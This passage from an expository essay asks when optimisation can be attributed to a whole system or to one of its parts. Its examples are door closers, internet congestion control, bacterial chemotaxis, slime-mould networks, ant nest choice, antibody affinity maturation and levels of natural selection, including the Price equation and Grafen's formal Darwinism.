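where D is the strength of the damper and K the stiffness of the spring. The designer chooses these so that the door shuts quickly and gently and people can still push it open. It is a perfectly good piece of controller design, but it doesn't fit the standard picture.

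To describe a door closer as a controller that acts on measurements, we would have to say that it measures the door's angle, calculates the door's speed and acceleration, and applies a force that depends on all three. Engineers avoid controllers that calculate acceleration from position, because the calculation greatly amplifies measurement noise. A door closer doesn't measure anything, so it doesn't have this problem. It also can't be connected at any moment, as a processor can, because the door and the closer have to be in matching positions and moving at matching speeds before anyone can bolt them together.

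The direction of the signals is also unclear. A control theorist would treat the angle as the closer's input and the force as its output. Mechanically, it is more natural to say that a force acts on the closer and changes its angle, as we would say of the door. Willems concludes that, as connected mechanical systems, the door and the closer play completely symmetric roles. He mentions car dampers as another example.

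Willems's behavioural approach describes a system by the courses of events it allows, without dividing its variables into inputs and outputs. *Open Dynamical Systems and their Control* (Willems, 1998) applies this approach to control. The plant and the controller each obey their own laws, and once they are connected, the variables they share must satisfy both sets of laws. A good controller leaves only the courses of events we want. For example, a door on its own can stay open at any angle, but once it is fitted with a closer, it stays open only if someone holds it.

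So "controller" and "controlled" need not be physical categories. Willems keeps the distinction between controller and plant, but he thinks only the history of the arrangement justifies it. For example, a door closer counts as the controller because somebody added it to an existing door. Attribution would then depend on how a device was made, even for a device we can watch working.

This claim seems too strong for the door. Someone who knew nothing about its history could move the closer to another door and see that one shut too, or take the closer off and see the first door stay open. But these experiments would pick out only the spring and the damper, not the whole closer. Only the sum of the two masses appears in the equation, so moving a kilogram from the closer to the door would not change how the door shuts.

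Willems also accepts that signals sometimes have a real direction. If someone imposes a voltage on the input of an operational amplifier, a common electronic component, the output follows, but imposing a voltage on the output doesn't produce the matching input. Similarly, a lower price makes a sender on the internet link transmit faster, but forcing the sender to transmit faster doesn't lower the price at its input. We can therefore distinguish sensing from acting in a sender by experiment, which we can't do in a door closer.

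### Does every stable system minimise something?

The energy in a door closer falls as the door shuts, because the damper turns it into heat. This energy is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never rises as a system runs and is lowest where the system comes to rest. Engineers use Lyapunov functions to prove that systems are stable. Mathematicians have shown that, under mild conditions, every system that reliably settles at a resting point has one.

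One could object to everything said about networks so far that if every stable system minimises some quantity, it is unsurprising that the internet does. Kelly and colleagues may seem to invite this objection, because they proved that their rules are stable by using the network's implicit objective as a Lyapunov function. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues say that any rule by which loads respond to frequency implies some cost function that the grid minimises.

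The two-sender example has a Lyapunov function that is much simpler than total utility, namely (p − 1)², the squared distance of the price from 1. Its values over the first four rows of the table are 1, 0.49, 0.21 and 0.07. But to write it down, one must already know that the price will end at 1. If the link's capacity falls to 1.5, the price will rise to 2 and this function will increase. Total utility, by contrast, can predict the new result in advance:

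| Change to the example | Rates that maximise total utility | Matching price | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 2 | 1 | Settles there |
| Capacity falls to 1.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 2 | Settles there |
| First sender's utility becomes 2 log x | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.33 | Settles there |
| Capacity rises to 6 | 2 and 4 | 0.5 | Price swings between about 0.35 and 0.85 |

The last row shows that the attribution can also be wrong, so it isn't an empty claim. At the higher capacity, a step of 0.2 is too large, so the link overshoots in each direction and the network never reaches the best rates. A step of 0.05 would be small enough for the network to reach them.

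The same comparison applies to the grid. To prove stability, Zhao and colleagues used a weighted sum of the squared distances of the frequencies and flows from their final values, so the function is defined in terms of the answer. Their optimisation problem includes only the costs of the loads and the amount of power to rebalance, and it can be solved before the disturbance happens. For the internet, Athuraliya and Low's *An Empirical Validation of a Duality Model of TCP and Queue Management* (2001) reports that simulations supported the model of senders and queues as a joint optimiser.

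Not every protocol maximises a total. Chiang and colleagues report that researchers who worked backwards from some protocols for sharing a radio channel found a game in which each device maximises its own utility. The protocol that chooses routes between large networks corresponds to a different problem, that of finding a stable set of paths. These results suggest that the method cannot be used to attribute a common objective to every system that reaches a stable state.

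Successful prediction isn't enough to make something an optimiser in any demanding sense. A weight hanging on a spring comes to rest where its energy is lowest, and if we double the weight, the same principle predicts the new resting point. Nobody invented the energy function after seeing the result, so the spring passes this test as well as the network does.

Nagel's requirement of independent variables excludes the spring, as it excluded the ball in a valley, because the spring's pull depends directly on its length. The network meets it because we can cut the connection between the price and a sender. Suppose the second sender stops receiving the price and keeps sending at 2 units, and the link's capacity then falls to 1.5. The price will rise without limit and drive the first sender's rate towards zero, but the link will still be overloaded.

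## Organisms and colonies that optimise without a central part

Biologists have to discover by experiment the rules that cells and insects follow, whereas engineers wrote the rules that senders and routers follow. In a few cases, biologists know enough to ask which part of the organism or colony does the optimising. A bacterium, a slime mould and an ant colony all get good results with no central part controlling the rest. The immune system improves its antibodies in small structures that biologists can see under a microscope.

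### How a bacterium resets its sensors

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in fairly straight runs, separated by tumbles that leave it facing in a random direction. It can't steer, but it tumbles less often while the nutrient concentration around it is rising, so its runs towards food last longer than its runs away. Biologists call this movement chemotaxis.

To detect an improvement, the cell has to compare the present with the recent past. Receptors on its surface send a signal that makes it tumble. When a nutrient binds to them, they become less active and the cell tumbles less. If the concentration then stays constant, the receptors return towards their earlier activity. This is called adaptation, and it is perfect if the activity returns to the same level whatever the new concentration. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation*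 compares adaptation to the way people stop noticing a smell in a room. It adds that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare, and that a cell may do well enough without it.

Two enzymes bring the receptors back. CheR attaches small chemical tags, methyl groups, which make the receptors more active, and CheB takes them off. In 1997 Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler proposed a model in which CheR works at a constant rate and CheB removes tags only from active receptors. In simplified form,

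change in methylation per second = r − b × activity

where r is CheR's rate and b depends on how much CheB there is. Methylation stops changing only when the activity equals r/b, and the nutrient doesn't appear in that ratio.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that r is 0.2 and b is 0.5, so the resting activity is 0.4, and that activity equals methylation minus the effect of the nutrient. A burst of nutrient lowers the activity by 0.3, to 0.1. In the next second CheR adds 0.2 and CheB removes only 0.05, so the activity rises to 0.25. It then rises to 0.325, then to about 0.36, and eventually returns to 0.4. By then methylation has risen from 0.4 to 0.7, and it stays there as long as the nutrient remains.

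Engineers call this integral feedback, because the controller adds up past errors and acts on the total. Here methylation is the running total. In a 2000 paper, Tau-Mu Yi, Yun Huang, Melvin Simon and John Doyle showed that exact adaptation in chemotaxis results from this kind of loop, as *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level* reports.

Uri Alon, working with Barkai, Leibler and Michael Surette, had already tested the model in living cells by changing the amounts of the proteins. The cells' resting behaviour and the time they took to adapt varied widely, but the precision of adaptation did not. The invented numbers give the same result. If we halve the amount of CheB, b falls to 0.25 and the resting activity rises to 0.8. After the same burst of nutrient, the activity still returns to 0.8, but more slowly.

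None of these proteins contains the target. CheR adds tags at the same rate whatever the receptors are doing, and CheB doesn't detect how far the activity is from 0.4. That figure is a ratio of two rates, so it is a property of the circuit. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* argues that the way the cell detects changes over time depends on methylation and demethylation, and not on the later steps that carry the signal to the motors. We can therefore attribute the regulation of receptor activity to a small part of the cell, the receptors and both enzymes together. Changing r or b gives the circuit a new target, which it reaches as accurately as the old one, while a fault in the motor doesn't change the target.

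The same paper shows that methylation also filters out noise, and proposes that evolution has moved *E. coli* towards an optimum. If so, natural selection did the tuning, and a swimming cell does not repeat it.

A steady level of receptor activity would also be an odd goal for a bacterium. *Optimality Principles in the Regulation of Metabolic Networks* argues that adaptations are indispensable to organisms but are not their objective, which is to keep their biological functions going in a changing environment. A cell glued to a microscope slide can adapt exactly without getting any closer to food. Adaptation widens the range of nutrient levels to which the cell can respond. *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology* explains that the receptors become less sensitive as nutrient levels rise, so they don't saturate and can still respond to a further rise.

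To navigate well to food, the cell needs sensors and motors that suit each other, not only a wide sensing range. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) point out in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* that every turn the cell makes changes what its sensors detect next, which can keep them far from their resting state. So reaching food is an objective of the whole swimming cell, while the methylation circuit has the narrower objective of holding receptor activity steady.

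Most bacteria are harder to divide into parts in this way. Hamadeh, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Feedback Control Architecture and the Bacterial Chemotaxis Network*, note that most have several versions of *E. coli*'s chemotaxis proteins and more complex pathways. We also cannot infer integral feedback just from watching a cell adapt. *Transient dynamic phenotypes as criteria for model discrimination* mentions another mechanism for adaptation, the incoherent feed-forward loop, in which a signal affects the output by two routes with opposite effects.

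### A slime mould in a maze

*Physarum polycephalum* is a slime mould with no nervous system. It is a single giant cell that spreads out as a network of tubes with fluid flowing through them. *Physarum Can Compute Shortest Paths* (Bonifaci, Mehlhorn and Varma, 2011) describes an experiment that Nakagaki, Yamada and Tóth published in 2000. Nakagaki's team covered the floor of a maze with pieces of the mould, which merged, and put oatmeal in two places. Within a few hours the mould had withdrawn from the dead ends and longer routes and lay along the shortest path between the two piles. The team repeated this with different mazes and got the same result.

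In 2010 Atsushi Tero and colleagues laid out 36 pieces of food in the pattern of the cities around Tokyo. The mould connected them with a network comparable to the real railways in cost, efficiency and ability to survive a broken link. This is weaker evidence of optimisation than solving a maze with one shortest path. Cheaper railways are usually more fragile, so there is no single right answer, and the study compared the mould's network with the railways Japan's engineers had built, not with a known optimum.

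Tero and others had earlier proposed a rule for how the tubes change. Fluid enters the network at one food source at a rate of 1 and leaves at the other. A tube resists the flow more if it is long and less if it is wide, so that its resistance is its length divided by its diameter. Each tube then follows

rate of change of diameter = flow − diameter

where only the size of the flow matters, not its direction. A tube that carries more than its diameter widens, and one that carries less shrinks.

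Suppose two tubes join the food sources directly, one of length 1 and the other of length 2, and both start with a diameter of 0.5. The shorter tube has half the resistance, so it gets two thirds of the flow. To follow the rule by hand, we can move in large steps and give each tube a new diameter equal to the flow it has just carried:

| Round | Diameter of short tube | Diameter of long tube | Flow in short tube | Flow in long tube |
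|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

The short tube's lead doubles in every round. If somebody stretched the short tube to a length of 3 after the third round, the other tube would start to recover and would be the wider one six rounds later.

Bonifaci and colleagues proved that under this rule the flow in any network ends up on the shortest path, whatever the starting diameters, as long as they are all above zero. If several paths tie for shortest, the flow ends up confined to them. Earlier work by Miyaji and Ohnishi had covered only networks that can be drawn flat without crossings, with both food sources on the edge of the same region.

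Each tube only matches its diameter to its flow, and none measures the length of a route. A single tube carrying all the fluid would settle at a diameter of 1 whether it was a millimetre or a metre long. Short routes have an advantage only when tubes share the same fluid, because widening one tube then takes flow from the others. Flow plays the same role in the mould as the price did for senders on the internet. We must therefore attribute the optimisation to the network as a whole.

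The mathematics gives a further reason for caution about what the network optimises. The proof that the rule works needed a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls as the network changes, and the paper reports that it was found through analysis, computer simulation and guesswork. Its main term is the total length of tube, weighted by diameter and divided by the capacity of the network's narrowest bottleneck, which the paper interprets as the cost of the hardware. For two or more tubes side by side, the paper lists several other quantities that also fall. In the table, the average distance that the fluid travels falls from 1.33 to 1.06, and the average length of tube, weighted by diameter, falls from 1.50 to 1.11. Because several quantities fall together, the fact that one of them falls doesn't show that it is the network's objective. As with the internet link, the better description is the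 one that can be worked out in advance, which here is the shortest path.

The proof is about one version of the model. Biologists have also suggested a version in which a tube's response levels off at high flows, and in 2011 nobody had proved that it converges. Bonifaci and colleagues showed that the losing tubes vanish exponentially fast if the directions of flow eventually stop changing, but they could not prove that this always happens. For networks where fluid enters or leaves at many places, they proved that the network approaches a resting state. If two resting states have the same total of flow times tube length, the network need not approach the one with the lowest total.

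Some theorists would object to crediting the mould with a goal on this evidence. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue that returning to a preferred state is far too easy a test of agency, because a flame, a hurricane and a thermostat can all show stable behaviour. If we find an agent wherever an observer can name a preferred state, they say, we can no longer distinguish the standards a system generates for itself from the functions somebody assigns to it. Agency is a stronger notion than optimisation, but their objection also applies to the maze experiment. The experimenters chose the shortest path as the mark of success, and a computer running the same rule finds it without needing food. For path length, the result supports as-if optimisation by the whole network. The mould may well have its own interest in reaching food without spreading itself thin, but the proof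 doesn't depend on that.

The mould also chooses its food inconsistently. *Available and unavailable decoys in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus spp.) decision-making* lists slime moulds, studied by Latty and Beekman, among the organisms in which biologists have reported decoy effects. A decoy is an option that nobody should want, added to a choice between two others. It often makes the option it most resembles look better. A decoy would not change the choice of something that ranked its options by a fixed standard, so it is a useful test of whether an organism, or a group of them, has such a standard.

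### Ant colonies and lone ants

A whole colony of *Temnothorax* ants can live inside an acorn. When their nest breaks, scouts look for another. A scout that likes a site returns and leads one nestmate there. The nestmate inspects the site herself and may then recruit others. Good sites gain support faster than poor ones. Once enough ants are at a site, the scouts stop leading nestmates one at a time and start carrying the rest of the colony there.

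Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes a 2009 experiment in which Susan Edwards and Stephen Pratt gave 26 ant colonies a choice between two nests. One nest was dark inside, which the ants like, but had a large entrance, which they don't. The other had a small entrance but was bright. The colonies divided about equally between them. When Edwards and Pratt added a decoy, for instance a nest like the bright one but brighter still, the colonies' preferences didn't change.

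Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, gave lone ants and colonies the same kind of choice. The lone ants changed their preference between the two good nests depending on their experience of the decoy, but the colonies again did not.

This is probably because scouts in a colony don't compare nests, since most of them see only one. Averaging alone can't explain it, because a bias shared by every ant would remain in the average. Robinson, Feinerman and Franks (2014), in *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*, tested how far a colony can do without comparisons by individual ants. They glued a radio tag to every worker in six colonies and fitted automatic doors to two new nests, one dark and one bright. In one treatment, an ant that had entered either nest could not enter the other until the colony had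 chosen. In the control, every ant could enter both.

The colonies chose just as well without comparisons:

| Distance between new nests | Comparison blocked | Comparison allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 45 cm (three colonies) | All three chose the good nest | All three chose the good nest |
| 10 cm (three colonies) | One chose the good nest, two split | All three split |

The median time before the ants began carrying nestmates was 38 minutes in both treatments. Six colonies are too few to rule out a small effect, and the doors interfered with recruiting, which probably caused some of the splits. Still, four of the six colonies in the first treatment moved into the better nest, though no ant had the information to tell which nest was better. Robinson and colleagues think each ant applies a simple threshold, accepting a nest if it meets her own standard and otherwise continuing to search. Consistent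 with this, ants shut out of the good nest after seeing the poor one searched for longer.

This does not require ants. *Nature of collective decision-making by simple yes/no decision units* describes simulated units that could only accept or reject an option. A third, inferior option affected the choices of some units but not the collective choice.

So an individual ant evaluates a single nest, and the colony compares nests. More precisely, a changing group of scouts, roughly a fifth of the workers, makes the choice. Of the 633 workers in the six colonies, only 147 made two or more nest visits before the decision when comparison was blocked, and only 115 when it was allowed. The queen and the brood were carried and took no part in the choice. Nobody has found a smaller part within the group of scouts that does the choosing. Together the scouts carry out selection in Demski's sense, since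 they find candidate nests, evaluate them and keep one. This account of how a colony chooses a home holds whether or not natural selection acts on colonies as units.

Lone ants sometimes choose better than colonies. Sasaki, Granovskiy and Mann (2013), in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, varied the difference in quality between two nests. Colonies chose the better nest more often than lone ants did when the difference was small, but less often when it was large. The science writer Yong (2013) reports in *Madness of Crowds* that in the easiest choices, between a dark nest and a glaringly bright one, lone ants were right 90 per cent of the time and colonies never did better than 80 per cent.

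Recruitment explains both results. It amplifies a slight difference between nests that one ant could easily misjudge. But if several scouts happen to find the bad nest early, they can reach the number needed for a move before any scout has recruited others to the good one. The ants at the bad nest don't know that a far better one exists, whereas a lone ant visits both and can see the difference. A colony that picks the worse nest a fifth of the time when the choice is easy is still choosing, but it would be an overstatement to say that it maximises the quality of its home.

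With more options, the colony regains its advantage. Science News reports an experiment with eight nests, half of them good, in which lone ants chose a good one 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. In whole colonies, each ant visited one or two sites, and the group still found a good home.

In *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018) compared how long lone ants and colonies took to choose a nest. If a chooser weighs options against each other, choosing should take longer with two options than with one. If it evaluates each option separately until one reaches a threshold, choosing should take less time with two, because the first to reach the threshold is chosen. Lone ants were slower with two nests than with one, and colonies were faster. They were about equally accurate, choosing the poor nest in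 16 and 18 per cent of cases. Judged only by which nest it chose, a colony might have seemed to decide the way an ant does, on a larger scale.

These experiments also show a difficulty with studying any part in isolation. According to the paper on timing, workers rarely decide alone in nature and did not evolve to do so. An ant taken out of her colony has to visit every nest and compare them, which she doesn't normally do. Lone ants are susceptible to decoys, but scouts working in a colony may never be.

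Biologists decide which nest is better mostly from what ants have chosen before. In *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, Chan, Weinberg and colleagues (2026) offered ten colonies six pairs of nests that differed in brightness, height and entrance width. Colonies chose the supposedly better nest more often when the two differed in three respects than in one, and darkness seemed to matter most. But when only the height differed, the colonies tended to choose the lower nest, which the experimenters had ranked as worse. Either the colonies made a mistake or the ranking was wrong, and we can't tell which by counting choices. The test with decoys avoids this problem because it requires only that the ants be consistent.

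Chan and colleagues did not repeat that test, so the contrast between inconsistent ants and consistent colonies still rests mainly on work by Pratt's group. We also can't assume that other insects behave like lone ants. Earlier researchers reported decoy effects in honeybees, but *No evidence of a decoy effect in bees* (Armand, 2026) found none.

### Where the body improves its antibodies

After an infection or a vaccination, the body's antibodies come to bind their target more and more tightly over several weeks. Immunologists call this affinity maturation. It takes place in germinal centres, temporary structures in the lymph nodes and the spleen, where B cells, the cells that make antibodies, go through the same cycle many times:

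1. In one zone of the germinal centre the B cells divide, and an enzyme called AID introduces random mutations into their antibody genes. The rate is about one per thousand letters of DNA at each division, roughly a million times the normal one.
2. In a neighbouring zone each B cell uses the antibodies on its surface to pull pieces of the target off other cells. It then displays fragments of what it has captured to helper T cells.
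3. B cells that display the most get the most help from the T cells and go back to divide again. Most of the others die.

Affinity maturation is also selection in Demski's sense. Unlike nest choice, it happens in a fixed place, and biologists can interfere with one step at a time. Mice without AID still form germinal centres, but their B cells don't mutate their antibody genes, so there are no new variants to select from.

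In 2010, Gabriel Victora and colleagues interfered with the second step. They delivered the target to some of the B cells through a different receptor, so those cells displayed plenty of it even if their antibodies bound it weakly. The T cells still helped these B cells, which went on to multiply. The intervention made the evaluation inaccurate but left the rest of the machinery working normally, as the candle under the thermostat's sensor did.

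In this case, the optimising can be attributed to a part. The heart and the liver keep the B cells alive, but altering those organs doesn't change which antibodies are selected, and a different vaccine directs the same machinery at a different target. The objective is also narrower than the patient's health. The process favours tight binding to whatever the B cells can capture, and it can improve antibodies against the body's own tissues as readily as antibodies against a virus.

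Inside the germinal centre, though, no single part does the optimising, much as with the ants. Each T cell responds to the few B cells it meets, and the ranking of B cells comes from thousands of such meetings. The process is also less strict than the three steps suggest, because B cells that bind the antigen fairly weakly often survive alongside the best ones.

The steps may not be independent of one another. Julia Merkenschlager and colleagues reported in 2025 that in vaccinated mice the B cells with the tightest-binding antibodies divide more but mutate less at each division, so the result of the test in one zone affects how much variation the cells produce in the other. Immunologists had long assumed that B cells mutate at a fixed rate. A fixed rate would be wasteful, because most mutations do harm and the best cells, which divide most, would accumulate the most mutations.

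## The level at which natural selection acts

Biologists often describe the products of natural selection as if they were trying to maximise something, but they disagree about which products to describe this way. Darwin's answer was the organism. Richard Dawkins argued for the gene in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), and others have proposed groups, such as herds and insect colonies.

Genes are parts of organisms, and organisms are parts of groups, so we can attribute the same evolutionary change to any of the three. Suppose a squirrel has a gene that makes it call when it sees a hawk. Calling endangers the squirrel but warns its neighbours, many of which are relatives with the same gene. If the gene spreads, we can say that it spread by saving other copies of itself, that squirrels call because this helps their relatives to reproduce, or that groups with more callers lost fewer members. A complete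 record of births, deaths and genes would be consistent with all three descriptions.

We need to separate two questions. One is whether the population changes because of differences in reproduction between genes, organisms or groups. The other is which of these ends up with traits that look designed for its own benefit. Gardner and Grafen (2009), in *Capturing the superorganism*, attribute the slow progress on group adaptation partly to a failure to separate them.

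### Splitting the change between two levels

George Price published a method for answering the first question in 1970 and extended it to groups in 1972. Suppose a population contains two types, A and B. Let z be 1 for an A and 0 for a B, so that the average of z is the share of As. Let w be an individual's fitness, which here means its number of offspring, and assume that offspring have the same type as their parent. The share of As in the next generation is then the average of w × z, divided by the average of w. If we subtract the old share and multiply by average fitness, we get

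w̄ × Δz̄ = average of (w × z) − w̄ × z̄ = Cov(w, z)

where a bar marks an average and Δ a change. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and type, which is positive if As tend to have more offspring than Bs.

Now divide the population into groups of equal size, and let W and Z be a group's average fitness and its share of As. By the same definition of covariance, the average of w × z inside a group is the group's own covariance plus W × Z. Averaging this over all the groups and subtracting w̄ × z̄ gives the two-level equation:

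w̄ × Δz̄ = average of Cov(w, z) within groups + Cov(W, Z) between groups

The within-group term measures how much As outbreed the Bs in their own group, and the between-group term measures how much groups with more As outbreed groups with fewer. Price's full equation also has a term for differences between offspring and their parents. *The Price equation program* (2018) derives the two-level version by treating whole groups as the units, so this term covers the changes within each group.

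For example, suppose an A always has 2 offspring and a B always has 1, whatever group they live in. One group is 75 per cent A and another of the same size is 25 per cent A, so their average fitnesses are 1.75 and 1.25. Each group differs from the overall average by 0.25 in its share of As and by 0.25 in its fitness, so the between-group term is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The within-group term is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Dividing their sum, 0.25, by the average fitness of 1.5 gives a rise of about 0.17 in the share of As, from 50 to 67 per cent.

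This method implies that a quarter of the natural selection acts on groups. But the groups have no effect on anyone's reproduction, and we could have predicted the result without knowing that they existed. The philosopher Elliott Sober made this objection in 1984 with an example in which tall organisms do better than short ones. Groups of tall organisms then do well too, but only because their members are tall. The philosopher Samir Okasha calls such effects "cross-level by-products", according to a review of his 2006 book *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

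### Asking whether the group makes a difference

In 1987 Heisler and Damuth proposed a different method, contextual analysis, which they took from the social sciences. It treats the composition of an individual's group as a further characteristic of that individual, and uses regression to separate the two influences on its fitness:

w = constant + β₁ × own type + β₂ × group's share of As + error

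The coefficient β₂ measures how much an individual's fitness would change with its group if its own type stayed the same. In the example, β₁ is 1 and β₂ is 0, so there is no group selection.

The method gives a more surprising answer when groups don't compete. Suppose each group has a fixed food supply, so that its members average 1 offspring each, but As still have twice as many as Bs in the same group. Biologists call this soft selection. In the group with 75 per cent As, an A has 1.14 offspring and a B has 0.57. In the other group, they have 1.6 and 0.8. Both groups have the same fitness, so Price's between-group term is zero. But an A does better in the group with fewer As, because it shares food with fewer big eaters. On average, an A has about 0.69 more offspring than a B in the same group, and β₂ has to be about −0.69 to cancel this advantage in the group averages.

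Altruism first interested many biologists in group selection. Suppose type A individuals help everyone in their group, though helping reduces their own number of offspring, and type B individuals don't help. Two groups of equal size start with 75 and 25 per cent As. In the first group, each A has 6 offspring and each B has 7, while in the second they have 2 and 3. The share of As falls in both groups, from 75 to 72 per cent and from 25 to 18 per cent. But the group with more As grows so much faster that the share of As in the whole population rises from 50 to about 56 per cent.

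| Example | Price: within groups | Price: between groups | Contextual: own type | Contextual: group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness 2 and 1 in every group | 0.188 | 0.063 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Average output fixed at 1 | 0.129 | 0 | 0.171 | −0.043 |
| Altruists | −0.188 | 0.438 | −0.250 | 0.500 |

The two methods always divide the same total, apart from rounding. The contextual figures are β₁ times the variance of individual type and β₂ times the variance of group composition. We get them by substituting the regression into Cov(w, z), which is why *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) regards contextual analysis as a natural extension of the Price equation, with a specific model of what causes fitness, rather than an alternative to it. That is correct about the algebra, but a biologist still has to decide whether to call the 0.0625 group selection.

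In *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*, Okasha (2004) thought contextual analysis was clearly better for the first example and better on balance for soft selection. On soft selection, he acknowledged the strong objection that natural selection at any level seems to require differences in fitness at that level. He replied that a group's fitness can mean either how many organisms it contributes to the next generation or how many new groups it produces. The objection is certainly right if fitness means producing new groups, but fitness in these examples is measured only by counting organisms. In his 2006 book, he changed his view and preferred Price's method for soft selection.

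One could also defend Price's method by defining groups more strictly. Sober and David Sloan Wilson count organisms as a group for a trait only if they affect one another's fitness through that trait. In the first example, no organism's type affects another's fitness, so there are no groups to select. This definition removes the by-product problem but doesn't settle the disagreement about soft selection, where a neighbour's type does affect an organism's fitness.

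Okasha also tried both methods one level down, treating the paired genes in a body as the members and the organism as the group. Suppose AA, AB and BB organisms leave 16, 12 and 8 gene copies, and 8 of the 12 from an AB organism are A. An A gene then leaves 8 copies wherever it is, and a B gene leaves 4. As in the first example, the ratio is 2 to 1 in every group, so contextual analysis attributes all the natural selection to genes. If A and B are equally common and organisms mate at random, Price's method attributes half of it to organisms. Price's result seems much better, because AA organisms reproduce twice as much as BB ones.

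Okasha therefore doubted that we should use the same test at every level. A group's fitness in these examples is just the average of its members' fitness. A gene's fitness instead depends on the organism that carries it, since the gene gets copies into the next generation only because the organism has offspring.

### Is the level a matter of fact?

Conventionalists think that, at least in some cases, there is no fact about the level at which natural selection acts. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Dawkins compared the gene's and the organism's points of view to a Necker cube, a line drawing that we can see in either of two orientations. *Price's equation made clear* similarly describes kin selection, in which a trait spreads through its effects on relatives, and group selection as two ways of thinking about the same process. It calls the long debate between them "largely over nothing".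 According to *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, most biologists accept that the two are formally equivalent, although a growing number disagree. On both accounts, altruism spreads only if altruists interact with each other often enough. If both groups in the altruism example had contained 50 per cent As, neither would have outgrown the other and the share of As would have fallen.

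Realists reply that two formulas can give the same total without describing the same causes. *Beyond formal equivalence* makes this point about the Price equation, whose between-group term may represent selection between groups but may also include the effects of selection between individuals. *Towards a mechanistic foundation of evolutionary theory* objects more broadly that the equation only summarises what happened over one generation, and does so by counting individual organisms.

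We could settle much of the dispute about the examples by moving an A from the group with 75 per cent As to the group with 25 per cent and counting its offspring. In the first example it would still have 2. Under soft selection it would have 1.6 instead of 1.14, and if it is an altruist it would have 2 instead of 6. These results don't depend on which formula we choose, though our choice does affect whether we call soft selection "group selection". Okasha accepts that anyone could define the term to suit their side, but adds that some definitions describe the world better than others.

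Conventionalism is harder to defend when groups themselves reproduce. Suppose that large horses outbreed small ones within every species, but that species of small horses split into new species more often because their members are small. The number of species of small horses could then increase even while horses within each species were getting larger. We can't explain this increase by counting each horse's offspring. Okasha's 2006 book is realist about some episodes of natural selection and conventionalist about others. In *Facts, Conventions, and the Levels of Selection*, Bourrat defends realism and identifies the genuine levels by asking which things are functional units.

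A realist can think that natural selection acts on groups without thinking that groups maximise anything. In the altruism example, the As make their group grow faster, but the Bs are replacing them within it. To attribute an objective to the group, we need to know what kind of group natural selection would produce if it continued.

### When natural selection makes a maximising agent

Alan Grafen, a biologist at Oxford, has tried to prove when we may treat an organism as if it were maximising something. He calls this work formal Darwinism. It borrows from economics the idea of an agent with possible strategies and an objective function that scores them. The organism is the agent, its body and behaviour are its strategy, and the score is its inclusive fitness, which is its effect on its own reproduction and that of its relatives, with more weight for closer relatives. A squirrel that gives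 an alarm call can raise its inclusive fitness even if the call lowers its own chances of having offspring.

This is as-if optimisation, since a squirrel needn't calculate anything. And anyone can write down an objective function for anything, so Grafen needed to connect the score to what happens to genes. Gardner and Grafen list six links:

1. If every agent is optimal, natural selection changes no gene's frequency.
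2. If every agent is optimal, no rare new gene can spread.
3. If all agents fall equally short of the optimum, natural selection changes no gene's frequency.
4. If all agents fall equally short of the optimum, some rare new gene could spread.
5. If agents differ in their scores, every gene's frequency changes by its covariance with those scores.
6. If natural selection changes no gene's frequency and no rare new gene could spread, every agent is optimal.

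Gardner and Grafen then replaced the organism with a group, and inclusive fitness with the group's expected reproductive success. All six links hold for clonal groups, whose members are genetically identical. Such groups never contain both As and Bs, so there is no natural selection within them.

In another kind of group, members differ genetically but have the same expected number of offspring. Here the fourth link fails, and so does the sixth, which depends on it. For example, a defence against predators might work only if all ten members of a group join in. Every group would benefit from it, but a lone mutant has no effect, so its gene doesn't spread. The population can therefore get stuck with a poor defence.

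If groupmates differ both in their genes and in their expected reproduction, none of the links holds in general. Group selection therefore doesn't guarantee group adaptation, the evolution of traits that serve the group's reproduction. The biologist George Williams warned in 1966 that a trait can benefit a group by chance. A herd of fast deer may escape from wolves more often than a slow herd, but if speed evolved because it helped individual deer survive, it isn't an adaptation of the herd.

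Gardner and Grafen accept that no real group is completely free of internal natural selection. But they think some colonies, such as those of honeybees, where workers destroy eggs that other workers lay, come close enough for the description to be useful. They do not count this policing as an adaptation of the colony, because it has to exist before the colony can have adaptations. A worker may police the others because she is more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. Having sterile workers is not enough for a colony to qualify, since they can still be in conflict over how many males and females the colony raises.

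The original proof also assumed that groups had no classes, such as males and females, when biologists counted their members each generation. But insect colonies, the best candidates for group adaptation, do have classes. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2025) addresses this gap for species that can live only in colonies divided into breeders and helpers.

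### How much the links prove

Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, support Grafen's approach but show how much depends on the details. Suppose organisms with AA or BB die young and only those with AB survive. Two AB parents have AA, AB and BB offspring in the ratio 1 to 2 to 1, so half of their young die. The survivors are all AB again, so A and B remain equally common in every generation. Organisms differ in fitness as much as they could, but if all their other genes are identical, no gene frequencies change. This seems to break the fifth link.

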